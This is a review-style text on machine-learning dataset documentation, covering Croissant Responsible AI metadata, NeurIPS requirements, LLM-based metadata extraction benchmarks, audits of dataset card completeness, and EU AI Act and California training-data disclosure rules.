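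*Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a program for data that cannot leave a hospital or archive. It generates metadata records without requiring an upload. The program identifies the files and columns automatically, but users have to supply the Responsible AI fields.

In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, put more pressure on authors to complete those fields by warning that it might reject a paper without review if its Croissant file was invalid. Arda and colleagues cite surveys of authors whose papers were accepted, in which 16% reported trouble with submission, mostly with hosting the data or generating the file. An earlier test by Akhtar and colleagues found the format readable and understandable, but all nine volunteers came from Croissant's development community.

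Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must now include Responsible AI metadata. The organisers require only a minimal set of the 20 fields, and they flag submissions without the metadata during review. The conference's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* collects information from authors about limitations, biases, personal information, tested uses, social impact, synthetic content, any source datasets, and the people or software behind each stage of the work.

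According to the guidance in the editor, authors should describe the actual imbalance in their data, such as the countries most annotators came from, instead of writing that the data "may contain demographic bias". They should also explain how they made sure that their sources' licences were compatible, which might have stopped the team with the Swahili questions. But a validator can only confirm that a field contains text, so reviewers have to judge whether the text is specific and true. Authors may also sometimes link to a section of the paper instead of answering in the file.

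### Dataset card headers and bills of materials

Hugging Face also has a simpler format, the tags at the top of its dataset cards, which the site uses as search filters. For the Mwanza archive, the library could write "language: sw" and a few similar lines by hand. The tags are much easier to write than a full Croissant record, but they usually don't describe the table's columns, so software has to work those out.

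A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. Companies use these lists to find, for example, which of their products contain a faulty library. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe datasets too. CycloneDX has separate fields for the data's owners, stewards and custodians. SPDX has fields for known biases, intended uses and how to obtain the data. Its field for sensitive personal information accepts "yes", "no" or "no assertion", so a developer who hasn't checked doesn't have to answer "no".

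Croissant describes a dataset for potential users, while a bill of materials records which datasets were used in a particular product. Jewitt and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face have no machine-readable declaration of their training data. Bills of materials could provide this information if developers completed them.

### CroissantMiner

Hugging Face has over 500,000 public datasets and gained more than 32,000 a month in 2025, too many to document by hand. The information for the Responsible AI fields is often already in the research paper that introduced the dataset. Arda and colleagues tested how well language models can extract it.

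They collected 602 papers, mainly about datasets that people often download from Hugging Face. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each paper and drafted all 30 fields. For 102 of the papers, 22 unpaid volunteers with relevant experience, including eight co-authors, then compared the drafts with the text. At least three people rated each entry as correct, partially correct or not correct, which produced 9,595 ratings of 3,060 entries. A majority vote settled 95% of the entries, and two authors settled the rest. Nobody checked the drafts for the other 500 papers.

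On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. Most of the data behind that average comes from unchecked drafts. In the 102 checked papers, which the researchers had selected by hand, the average was 72%. The table shows the coverage of some fields and the best system's scores in the later test.

| Field | Documented in checked papers | Documented in unchecked papers, according to the drafts | Best system's score |
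|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Language | 81% | 93% | 0.70 |
| Licence | 24% | 19% | 0.42 |
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Biases | 74% | 49% | 0.66 |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% | 0.73 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% | 0.53 |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% | 0.74 |
| Missing data | 13% | 5% | 0.25 |

Annotators counted only what the paper stated, so the three quarters of datasets recorded as having no licence may include some with a licence on their download page. Papers are therefore a poor source for licences, one of the fields that developers most need. They are better on limitations, which researchers usually discuss anyway.

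### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators who rated an entry were unanimous in 61.5% of cases. Arda and colleagues also measured agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This score was 0.96 for whether the dataset was still being updated, but only 0.46 for the cleaning steps and 0.45 for how the makers had analysed the labels. Deciding whether a summary of several pages is complete takes more judgement than checking a date.

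Agreement on the publisher was slightly worse than chance, at −0.09. Some annotators named the site that hosted the data, some the conference or journal, and others the makers' employer. Arda and colleagues blame the way the publisher field is defined. For the Mwanza archive, one person might enter the library and another the newspaper company, and both answers would be reasonable.

### What the best score means

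The researchers used 14 of the checked papers for development and tested 24 systems on the other 88. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a single instruction covering all the fields, scored highest at 0.709. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.699, which is not a clear difference, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest among the single-instruction systems at 0.391.

The overall score is the average across all 30 fields, and some entries could earn partial credit, so a score of 0.709 does not mean that 71% of the entries were right. For seven core fields with definite answers, such as the licence, a program tested for an exact match with the checked entry. For the description, creator and citation, it measured how many words the two entries shared. Another language model, GLM-5, scored the Responsible AI fields 1, 0.5 or 0. A system got nothing for missing a fact in the paper or for supplying one that wasn't there, and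 fields that were correctly left blank did not count.

On 200 entries that included many difficult ones, GLM-5's verdict matched the human verdict in 71.5% of cases, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (72%). In 45 of the 57 disagreements, GLM-5's verdict was too generous, so the Responsible AI scores may be somewhat high.

It matters more that the annotators started the answer key from a model's drafts and kept most of them. To see whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the process on ten papers with drafts from GPT-5.4. On these papers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The order of the other systems hardly changed, and the researchers had already left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the main ranking. So the ranking seems fairly sound, but "human-checked" entries depend heavily on which model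 wrote the draft.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test and may do better, but they still can't extract a licence from a paper that doesn't mention it.

### One reading against four agent designs

Arda and colleagues expected that dividing the work into steps might help, and built four systems that did so. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four scored below the 0.709 that the same model achieved in a single reading:

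- ReAct (0.652) lets the model choose its own steps and tools.
- Parallel Specialists (0.647) gives each of five groups of fields to a separate call to the model.
- Triage + Critique (0.624) first predicts which fields the paper covers, then extracts the answers and checks them.
- Locator-Extractor (0.566) finds relevant passages and shows the model only those.

A single reading also scored highest with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though in one case by only 0.008. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single reading cost about 13 cents a paper, compared with 73 cents for Parallel Specialists.

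The agents lost points mainly by leaving fields blank. When a paper contained a Responsible AI answer, the single reading missed it 2.4% of the time and the agents missed it 10.9% to 14.8% of the time. For example, one paper described MMLU, a general-knowledge test whose questions students had collected. The specialist agent responsible for the annotators' backgrounds left its field empty, although two other fields in the same record mentioned "graduate and undergraduate students".

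Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Three of the agent designs could look up missing facts on sites such as Hugging Face, but the answer key covered only the paper. A correct licence from the dataset's own page would have scored zero if the paper did not give one. Those three designs scored between 0.13 and 0.27 on licences, while the single reading scored 0.42. The scoring cannot explain their lower scores on the Responsible AI fields, because that information came from the papers. A developer who wants the right licence should still let the system look beyond the paper.

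### MOLE and MetaGAI

Two other projects tested similar systems. One of them, MOLE, was built in 2025 by Alyafeai, who led the Masader catalogue, and two colleagues to extract more than 30 details from papers into Masader's schema. According to Arda and colleagues, the best model tested with MOLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.42%. This score is not directly comparable with CroissantMiner's 0.709 because the fields, papers and scoring were different. MOLE also does not produce Croissant records.

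Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, assembled 2,541 document sets, each containing a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Three small language models drafted reference cards from all three sources, and larger models edited the drafts. Two experts rated a sample of 100 on a five-point scale. The edited cards averaged about 4.1 and the unedited drafts 3.3, although one expert's ratings were consistently more than half a point lower than the other's.

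The systems in the test saw only the paper, so MetaGAI measures how much of the complete information they can recover from it. CroissantMiner, by contrast, counts a fact from outside the paper as an error. Zhang and colleagues report a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. A system that leaves fewer fields blank may therefore be less reliable, which matters if a conference or platform rewards complete forms.

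A related system, *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), has a language model search the dataset's paper first, then fill some of the blanks by adapting the contents of similar datasets' cards. This may be reasonable for file format, which many datasets share, but less so for licences or consent. Two Swahili newspapers can have the same format but different licences, and one newspaper's readers may have agreed to something that the other's did not.

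### The dispute over automation

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating any part of a datasheet, because they want dataset makers to think about every question. MLCommons says recording a dataset's history is "meant to be automated as much as possible". Both aims can be met for much of the record. Software is more reliable than a person's memory for recording when a program deleted duplicate articles, and few makers would learn much from typing out column names.

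The disagreement is sharper over consent, bias and limitations. A model can copy what a dataset's makers wrote about these in a finished paper, but by then they have already collected the data. If nobody asked how radio callers could withdraw their consent, the paper probably won't mention it, and an extraction system can't supply the missing information.

The case for using AI to draft documentation is strongest for old datasets. Their makers may no longer be working on them, as with BookCorpus, so drafting from the paper doesn't deprive the makers of a chance to reflect. Writing by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either. Pushkarna and colleagues saw makers copy answers from earlier cards, including wrong ones.

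Arda and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a model drafts the fields and authors review them, focusing on those that models often get wrong. They also want authors to explicitly approve any field on which annotators disagreed. This would save time, but authors may accept the drafts too readily. In the team's own experiment with GPT-5.4's drafts, reviewers tended to keep the draft they were shown, whichever model had written it, and a busy author before a deadline is unlikely to be stricter than a trained annotator.

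Blank fields may be more useful to authors than fluent drafts. If the software reported that a paper did not mention personal data, for example, the authors would have to answer that question themselves. However, Arda and colleagues found that models tended to fill in fields even when the paper had no answer. For a new dataset, it would be safer for the makers to answer the questions on consent, personal data and limitations before they start collecting data. A model could later copy those answers into Croissant and point out contradictions with the paper.

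## How completely are the forms filled in, and why are parts left blank?

Most audits of dataset documentation cover the years before 2025, when platforms and conferences largely let dataset makers decide how much to write. Hugging Face, for example, lets anyone upload a dataset without describing it. The largest audit, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), covers all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any text.

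Hugging Face suggests a five-section template for dataset cards. Yang and colleagues used software to look for the template's headings in each card and check whether any text followed. Among non-empty cards, 58% had the section for additional information, such as the licence and citation, 46% had the section describing the dataset, and 34% had the one on its structure. Only 15% had the section on how the makers created the dataset, which covers sources, annotators and personal information, and 8% had the one on social impact, biases and limitations.

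This method can miss discussions of bias that appear under unusual headings, and it gives full credit for a single vague sentence under the right heading. However, 84% of the headings matched the suggested ones, so unusual headings are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The 100 most downloaded datasets had much fuller cards, and 86% of these cards had all five sections. Even in these cards, the section on impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Dataset makers who wrote this section usually covered most of the suggested topics, averaging about 98 words. Makers seem to skip the section more often than they leave it unfinished.

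### Popular datasets on four platforms

For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin manually checked the download pages of 25 of the most popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They looked for 39 pieces of information about each dataset, most of them taken from the datasheet. Very few datasets had more than half. The table shows some of the results.

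| Information | Share of datasets with it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95% |
| What each item represents | 92% |
| Who hosts or maintains the dataset | 84% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| Updates to the dataset | 38% |
| Contact details for the owner | 30% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Consent (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
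| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of known errors | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Consent is among the largest gaps, since only two of the 38 datasets about people had any information on it. Information on maintenance is more mixed, as most pages named a host, but many gave no address for reporting errors and none let users look up errors that others had found.

How much a page recorded depended heavily on the platform. Every OpenML and UC Irvine page gave a licence, compared with 68% on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. Every UC Irvine page and 92% of Hugging Face pages linked to papers or systems that used the dataset, but no Kaggle or OpenML page did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields that each platform builds into its pages. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between Hugging Face and GitHub, which has no template for datasets. Only 9%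 of the GitHub descriptions had a section on the data's structure. The two sites host different datasets, but a platform seems able to get more information by providing a place for it.

The sample favours old datasets because datasets take time to become popular. None of the OpenML or UC Irvine datasets had been updated since the start of 2021, so the figures partly reflect earlier documentation habits. But people were still using these datasets, and nobody had filled the gaps in their documentation.

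### Dataset papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and asked authors for documentation from the start. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed 60 of the track's datasets. They used the first 30 to develop their method and the last 30, spread evenly over 2021 to 2023, for the main results. For each of 18 elements, a dataset passed or failed a minimum standard, and if it passed, it could also meet a standard of excellence fully, partly or not at all. Two reviewers scored each dataset and discussed their disagreements, after which their median agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

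The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. Every dataset passed on its purpose and its suitability for the task, and 93% passed on collection, processing and annotation. Authors have to explain these things anyway to publish a paper. No dataset passed on environmental footprint, which required a figure for the impact of making the dataset, or on "context awareness", which required a statement of how the authors' backgrounds might have influenced their choices. Some researchers would not count the lack of such a statement as a defect, so the overall scores depend partly on what Bhardwaj and colleagues think dataset makers should disclose.

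Documentation in the sample didn't improve as the conference tightened its rules. The median share of minimum standards that a dataset met fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The share of datasets with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. With about ten datasets a year, the latter drop is a difference of three datasets, too few to establish a decline.

NeurIPS authors still documented more than researchers who published in data journals, which specialise in papers describing datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares the two groups, using 232 NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. Maintenance plans appeared in 54% of the NeurIPS papers and 0.4% of the journal papers. Limits on how far the data generalises appeared in 65% and 8%, and social concerns in 58% and 12%. The conference's rules may have caused some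 of this difference, but NeurIPS authors also build datasets specifically for machine learning, while a biologist writing for a data journal may not expect anyone to train a model on the data.

### Audits since 2025

In 2025 NeurIPS made Croissant metadata compulsory. NeurIPS later reported that licence information was missing in 11.9% of cases, a description in 4.9% and a web address in 3.5%. The gaps were mainly in the initial submissions. Few authors filled in the Responsible AI fields, which were still optional.

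*Croissant Baker* includes a separate check of the 497 papers accepted that year. A program could retrieve a Croissant file for 426 of them, or 86%. Almost all the others gave no public address for a dataset. Of the 425 papers that did, only two lacked a file.

The same authors therefore completed the compulsory fields and mostly ignored the optional ones. This is better evidence that a requirement has an effect than a comparison between a conference and a journal, but the compulsory fields also took less work. The main hosting platforms generate these core fields automatically, whereas authors have to write the optional Responsible AI entries themselves. Some authors may have left those entries blank to avoid the work, and would have skipped a compulsory field too if they thought they could get away with it.

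The 2026 rules provide a better test, because the Responsible AI fields are now also compulsory and authors must still write them by hand. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, a submission that omits them may be rejected. The compulsory set has no separate field for consent or maintenance, so an author could satisfy the rules without stating whether the people in the data had agreed to its use, or who would correct it in five years.

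Outside the conference, Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdaQE-CG, examined 6,481 Hugging Face dataset cards in August 2025. They used a language model to sort each card's text into standard fields and assign a confidence level to each entry, then calculated a completeness score. The responsible-AI fields again had critical gaps. All the datasets had accompanying research papers, so the sample leaves out many casual uploads, whose cards are probably worse.

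The missing information often exists elsewhere. In the CroissantMiner study, 95% of the checked papers discussed limitations. The samples differ, but many dataset makers have probably described their data's weaknesses in a paper and never copied this to the download page.

### Full fields with little in them

All these audits mainly measure whether information is present. A program that counts filled fields would count a field as complete even if its content were wrong, as many licence labels on Hugging Face are, or copied from another dataset's card, as Pushkarna and colleagues saw makers do.

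Other answers are true but nearly useless. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, analysed ten datasheets and ten model cards, the equivalent documents for models, to see what software engineers could learn from them. They looked for good examples but still found repetition and uneven detail. In one datasheet, the makers answered the question about a list of errors with "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary". Peng and colleagues gave this answer half a point for relevance. A yes-or-no audit might give it a full point, although a reader learns only that no list exists yet.

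Bhardwaj and colleagues' results depended heavily on which of their two standards they applied. More than half the datasets met the minimum standard on 14 of the 18 elements, but more than half fully met the standard of excellence on only one. For "reliability", for example, dataset makers could meet the minimum by describing the videos their images came from, but they failed the higher standard if nobody else could get the videos to check.

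A completeness score can also discourage honesty. Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to several questions about BookCorpus because they could not find the answers. Counting such answers as blank gives dataset makers a reason to guess, but counting them as filled in lets makers complete a datasheet by writing "Unknown" in every field. Counting answered, unknown and blank fields separately would avoid both problems.

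### DataRubrics

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that reviewers should grade a dataset's quality instead of just checking that its documentation exists. It objects that conference checklists mostly accept "yes", "no" or "N/A", and that datasheets ask open questions without criteria for a good answer. As conferences receive more papers, reviewers have less time to assess quality themselves and may judge a dataset by its size or number of languages.

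Their proposal, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions: the sources of the data, the annotators, how new the data is, how well the makers explain its creation, its use in machine learning, the instructions to annotators, quality checks, human languages, other languages such as chemical notation, and whether the code is public. For each dimension, a person or a language model selects one or more labels with written definitions, gives a reason, and cites the supporting part of the paper.

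Four students from Nairobi transcribed the radio calls from Mombasa. On a checklist, the team could answer "yes" when asked whether people had annotated the data. With DataRubrics, the grader would have to find out who the students were, whether they were given written instructions with examples, and who checked their transcripts. If software had produced a first draft, the grader could select labels for both human and machine work. A paper that left out these details would get a worse result with DataRubrics, even though "yes" would still be an honest answer on the checklist.

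Winata and colleagues tried this on 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track between 2022 and 2024. One expert labelled each paper and a second checked the labels. They then re-examined 100 of the labels with help from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and concluded that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were about whether a person or a model had written the annotations, which authors could have stated in one sentence. The language model made similar mistakes when it graded papers alone.

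The researchers suggest that AI could help reviewers catch details they overlook. That seems plausible, but the 26% error rate came from a check that used the model's output. The rate may be too high if the researchers accepted some of the model's mistakes, as the annotators in the CroissantMiner study tended to do.

DataRubrics also shares a weakness with the documents it is meant to improve on, because its graders rely entirely on the paper. A false statement in a clearly written paragraph would earn a good grade. None of the ten dimensions in DataRubrics covers consent, licences or maintenance. A conference that used only this system would get more precise information about annotation, which is already among the better documented subjects, but no information about some of the largest gaps in documentation.

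### Why makers leave parts blank

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. The participants' usual documentation was ad hoc and short-sighted. They did not connect the questions with the harm a dataset might do, and they struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used, with as much automation as possible. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common these attitudes are, but the findings help explain why sections on social impact are so often missing.

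Most remedies are meant to save time. Automatic metadata has worked well for names, files and columns, as the near-universal Croissant files at NeurIPS show, but it does little to document consent or bias. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a tool that prompts data scientists to consider the sections of a model card while they are building the model, before they forget their reasons. A laboratory study found that the tool improved the quality of documentation. However, the tool is for models rather than datasets, and a laboratory study can't show whether a team with a deadline would keep responding to the prompts.

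Dataset makers who can't picture a reader might write better documentation if a real reader reviewed it. When reviewers at Pushkarna and colleagues' company asked why so many age labels were "unknown", the makers investigated and added a useful section to the data card. This is a single case, but the makers apparently hadn't thought of the question themselves. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts for reflection, and practical guidance on how features of a dataset could lead to harm. Such guidance takes fewer resources than a reviewer, but makers can ignore it more easily.

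Dataset makers who know what to write may still have little to gain from writing it. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners from various organisations about the obstacles to documentation. Peng and colleagues, summarising earlier research, list the lack of a clear purpose and of organisational incentives among the problems with documentation. Academic incentives look weak too. Winata and colleagues found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers included guidelines for data collection at similar rates. They infer that the conference's policy reached all its authors, but the result could equally mean that reviewers gave little credit for following it.

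Conference requirements are the remedy with the most evidence. Making metadata compulsory got most of the core fields filled in 2025, and in a NeurIPS survey, 63% of the 851 authors who replied rated the hosting and metadata rules as effective in improving quality standards. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 69% found the automatic metadata reports useful, but 11% had judged datasets from the papers alone, without opening the data. When reviewers do this, the rules mainly test whether the form has been filled in. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose adding a dedicated documentation reviewer, whose findings would count towards acceptance. By the end of their study, they needed about an hour to assess each dataset. At that rate, assessing all 1,995 papers submitted to the track in 2025 once would take roughly 2,000 hours.

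Knowledge about a dataset is also lost as the data passes between people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found existing documentation of public datasets "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Zhang and colleagues found that datasets with crowdsourced annotations tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.384, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They suggest that this reflects poor coordination and a lack of central oversight. Perhaps nobody can describe the whole process when many people label the data.

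Sharing the responsibility might help, because each person could record the stage they worked on. NeurIPS moves in this direction in its 2026 rules by asking who collected, annotated and processed the data. Yang and colleagues' figures give some indirect support, since companies followed the Hugging Face template more closely than individual academics did (0.34 against 0.16 on the study's scale). But companies may also have more staff and money. Following the template also isn't the same as giving more information, since the average company card had 219 words, compared with 427 for cards from universities and research laboratories.

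Fear of legal trouble is a plausible reason for leaving fields blank, but the evidence is indirect. A maker who admits that nobody asked for consent, or that a source forbids redistribution, creates written evidence that a potential opponent could use. Leaving the field blank feels safer, especially when nobody requires an answer. Product teams became more willing to answer Gebru and colleagues' legal and ethical questions once these were no longer in a separate section, but the change did not remove the risk and would not persuade a maker whose honest answer was that the data should never have been released.

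### Fuller cards and more downloads

Dataset makers would have a selfish reason to write good documentation if it attracted users. Yang and colleagues found that the 30.9% of datasets with documentation received 95.0% of all downloads on Hugging Face. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Zhang and colleagues also found a positive correlation between completeness and popularity in their 2025 sample.

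These figures don't show that the cards caused the downloads. Popularity could instead lead to fuller cards, because a maker with thousands of users gets questions and has good reason to write down the answers. Something else could also cause both. For example, a well-known laboratory may have the staff to write a full card and the reputation to attract users without one. Researchers would still download a famous benchmark with a blank card, since they need it to compare their results with earlier work. Just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so the 95.0% figure depends heavily on a few dozen famous datasets.

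Yang and colleagues partly accounted for age and subject by ranking datasets only against others from the same month and field. They also counted downloads of the models that used each dataset. Higher-ranked datasets still tended to have longer cards, so the pattern is not only due to older datasets having had more time to gain users and documentation. Reputation and data quality could still explain it.

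Yang and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of a "Usage" section, which gives instructions for loading and using the data. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. When they deleted the section from 567 cards, the average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732. They describe this as a 1.85% decrease in downloads, but no users saw the altered cards. The model had learned that popular datasets often have such sections, so it would predict a lower rank without one even if the instructions influenced nobody.

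Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised trial would be a better test. Researchers could add usage instructions to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar cards and compare downloads several months later. If the instructions increased downloads, dataset makers would have a reason to write them, though not necessarily to write about consent or limitations. A frank section on limitations might reduce downloads by deterring people for whom the data was unsuitable.

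## What must developers disclose by law, and are the disclosures useful?

The European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) now require AI developers to publish information about their training data. The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content. Both laws place the duty on the company that trains a model rather than on the people who made the datasets, so one document has to cover everything the model learned from, which may include hundreds of datasets and millions of websites.

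### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Providers must publish it alongside the model, for example on its download page.

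They also have to follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office published this six-page form on 24 July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three sections, the second of which has six parts:

- Section 1, general information: who the provider is and how to contact it, which model the summary covers, and broadly what kinds of data the provider used, such as text or images.
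- Section 2.1, public datasets: the names of the larger ones, with links, and a description of the rest.
- Section 2.2, private datasets: whether the provider licensed data from rights-holders or obtained it from other companies.
- Section 2.3, crawled and scraped data: which crawlers the provider used, when, and on what kinds of site. Large providers also list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content, and smaller companies can list fewer.
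- Section 2.4, user data: whether the provider trained on material from people who use its products.
- Section 2.5, synthetic data: whether AI models generated some of the data, and which models.
- Section 2.6, other sources.
- Section 3, processing: how the provider removed illegal content, and how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining. EU copyright law generally allows such mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights-holder has objected.

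Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models released earlier. The AI Office could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Legal disclosures and catalogue records

A catalogue record describes one source, while both laws let developers describe their sources as a group. The table compares the BigScience catalogue's main fields with the two legal documents.

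| Topic | BigScience catalogue | EU summary | California document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Tags for each source | General description of all the data | No specific item |
| Locations | Where the data creators live | Optional comment | No specific item |
| Custodians | Name, type, location and contact for each source | Contact for the model's provider | Sources or owners of the datasets |
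| Availability | Download link or contact for requests | Links to the larger public datasets | No specific item |
| Licences | Terms for each source | Whether the provider licensed any data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data; whether it is protected by intellectual property rights |
| Personal data | Likely kinds for each source (later dropped) | Use of data from the provider's users | Whether the datasets include personal information |

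Suppose a company licenses the text of *Gazeti la Ziwa*, the invented newspaper from Mwanza, and trains a large model on it. In the EU summary, the company would state that it had licensed private data and might mention news articles. In the California document, it would add that some of the data contained personal information. Unless the company chose to name each source, the woman who wrote to the newspaper about her illness could not tell from either document that her letter might be involved. She could, however, have found the librarian's address in the catalogue entry.

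The legal documents connect data to a particular model. Readers usually can't learn from a catalogue who trained on a dataset, but they can from the EU summary, at least for the larger public datasets.

### Five summaries graded

The AI Office did not explain how to judge whether a summary is good enough, so Blankvoort and colleagues devised a method with 242 checks, which they call metrics. Of these, 30 concern the document as a whole, 54 the general information, 141 the data sources and 17 the processing. Each metric tests one piece of information for one quality. For example, the provider's name and contact details share a box in the template but count as two metrics.

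An evaluator gives each metric 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then multiplies the result by a weight for importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension. The evaluator leaves out questions that don't apply, such as those about synthetic data when the provider used none, and converts the totals to percentages and letter grades.

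In January 2026 the researchers searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages and found four public summaries. They also graded a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that closely resembled the template but did not claim to be the legal summary.

| Model and publisher | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant detail |
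| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Readers have to consult research papers for details of public datasets |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself; no version information |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Details of synthetic data in the wrong field; web page hard to save |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections, including user data; vague or irrelevant answers |

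In the Phi-4 document, the answer to one question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This would not help a photographer find out where the data came from. But the low grades do not show that Microsoft broke the law. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it had until August 2027 to publish a summary.

The other four documents show that a provider can complete the template well without a large compliance department. The makers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, the kind of detail a data statement would include. However, organisations that publish early are probably the most committed to openness, so their grades are a poor guide to what reluctant companies will write.

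Some high grades also reflect how little was required or assessed. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively few details. Its summary scored 100% for transparency on all six sections about data sources and processing, but readers learn much less about the individual sources than they would from a full list of public datasets. Apertus's A+ for usefulness is based on only four of the eight sections, because the usefulness questions in the others did not apply.

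The published totals do not quite match the described method. Blankvoort and colleagues say they averaged the section scores, but Bielik's eight transparency scores average 93%, not the published 88%. The team may have given more weight to sections with more questions. The order of the models matters more than small differences in their scores.

More importantly, the researchers described no check against the training data, so a high grade does not mean that the entries are true, as with the audits of voluntary documentation. The usefulness score also does not show that a summary has been useful to anyone. One researcher assigned the scores and another verified them, and they acknowledge that they did not involve copyright holders, privacy groups or regulators. A better test would be to give the Apertus summary to twenty authors and see how many could work out whether their books were used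 to train the model.

### The large developers and the AI Office

Blankvoort and colleagues began their search with six prominent developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They found no summary from any of them, although many large providers had released updated models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. The AI Office's power to enforce the duty would not begin for another six months, so the result is little evidence of what the companies do when they risk a fine.

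Summaries can also be hard to find, because the law does not specify a page or an address for them. Bria AI's was a file on Google Drive, linked from its security and compliance page. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site, with an online form to guide providers. The site would work more like a catalogue, and anyone could see which companies had not published a summary. The researchers also want more questions with fixed answer options, because providers filled in the narrative fields so differently that the summaries were hard to compare.

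Three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers, on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes as a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have done several things already:

- checked whether their models count as general-purpose AI and whether they pose systemic risks;
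- drafted the necessary documentation;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, or complied with its three chapters in another way.

Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. If outsiders use these to report missing or evasive summaries, the AI Office will not have to find them all itself.

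### Data documentation for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage their data carefully from the start. They must consider where the data came from, why any personal data in it was originally collected, how the data was labelled and cleaned, what biases it may have and what is missing. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on.

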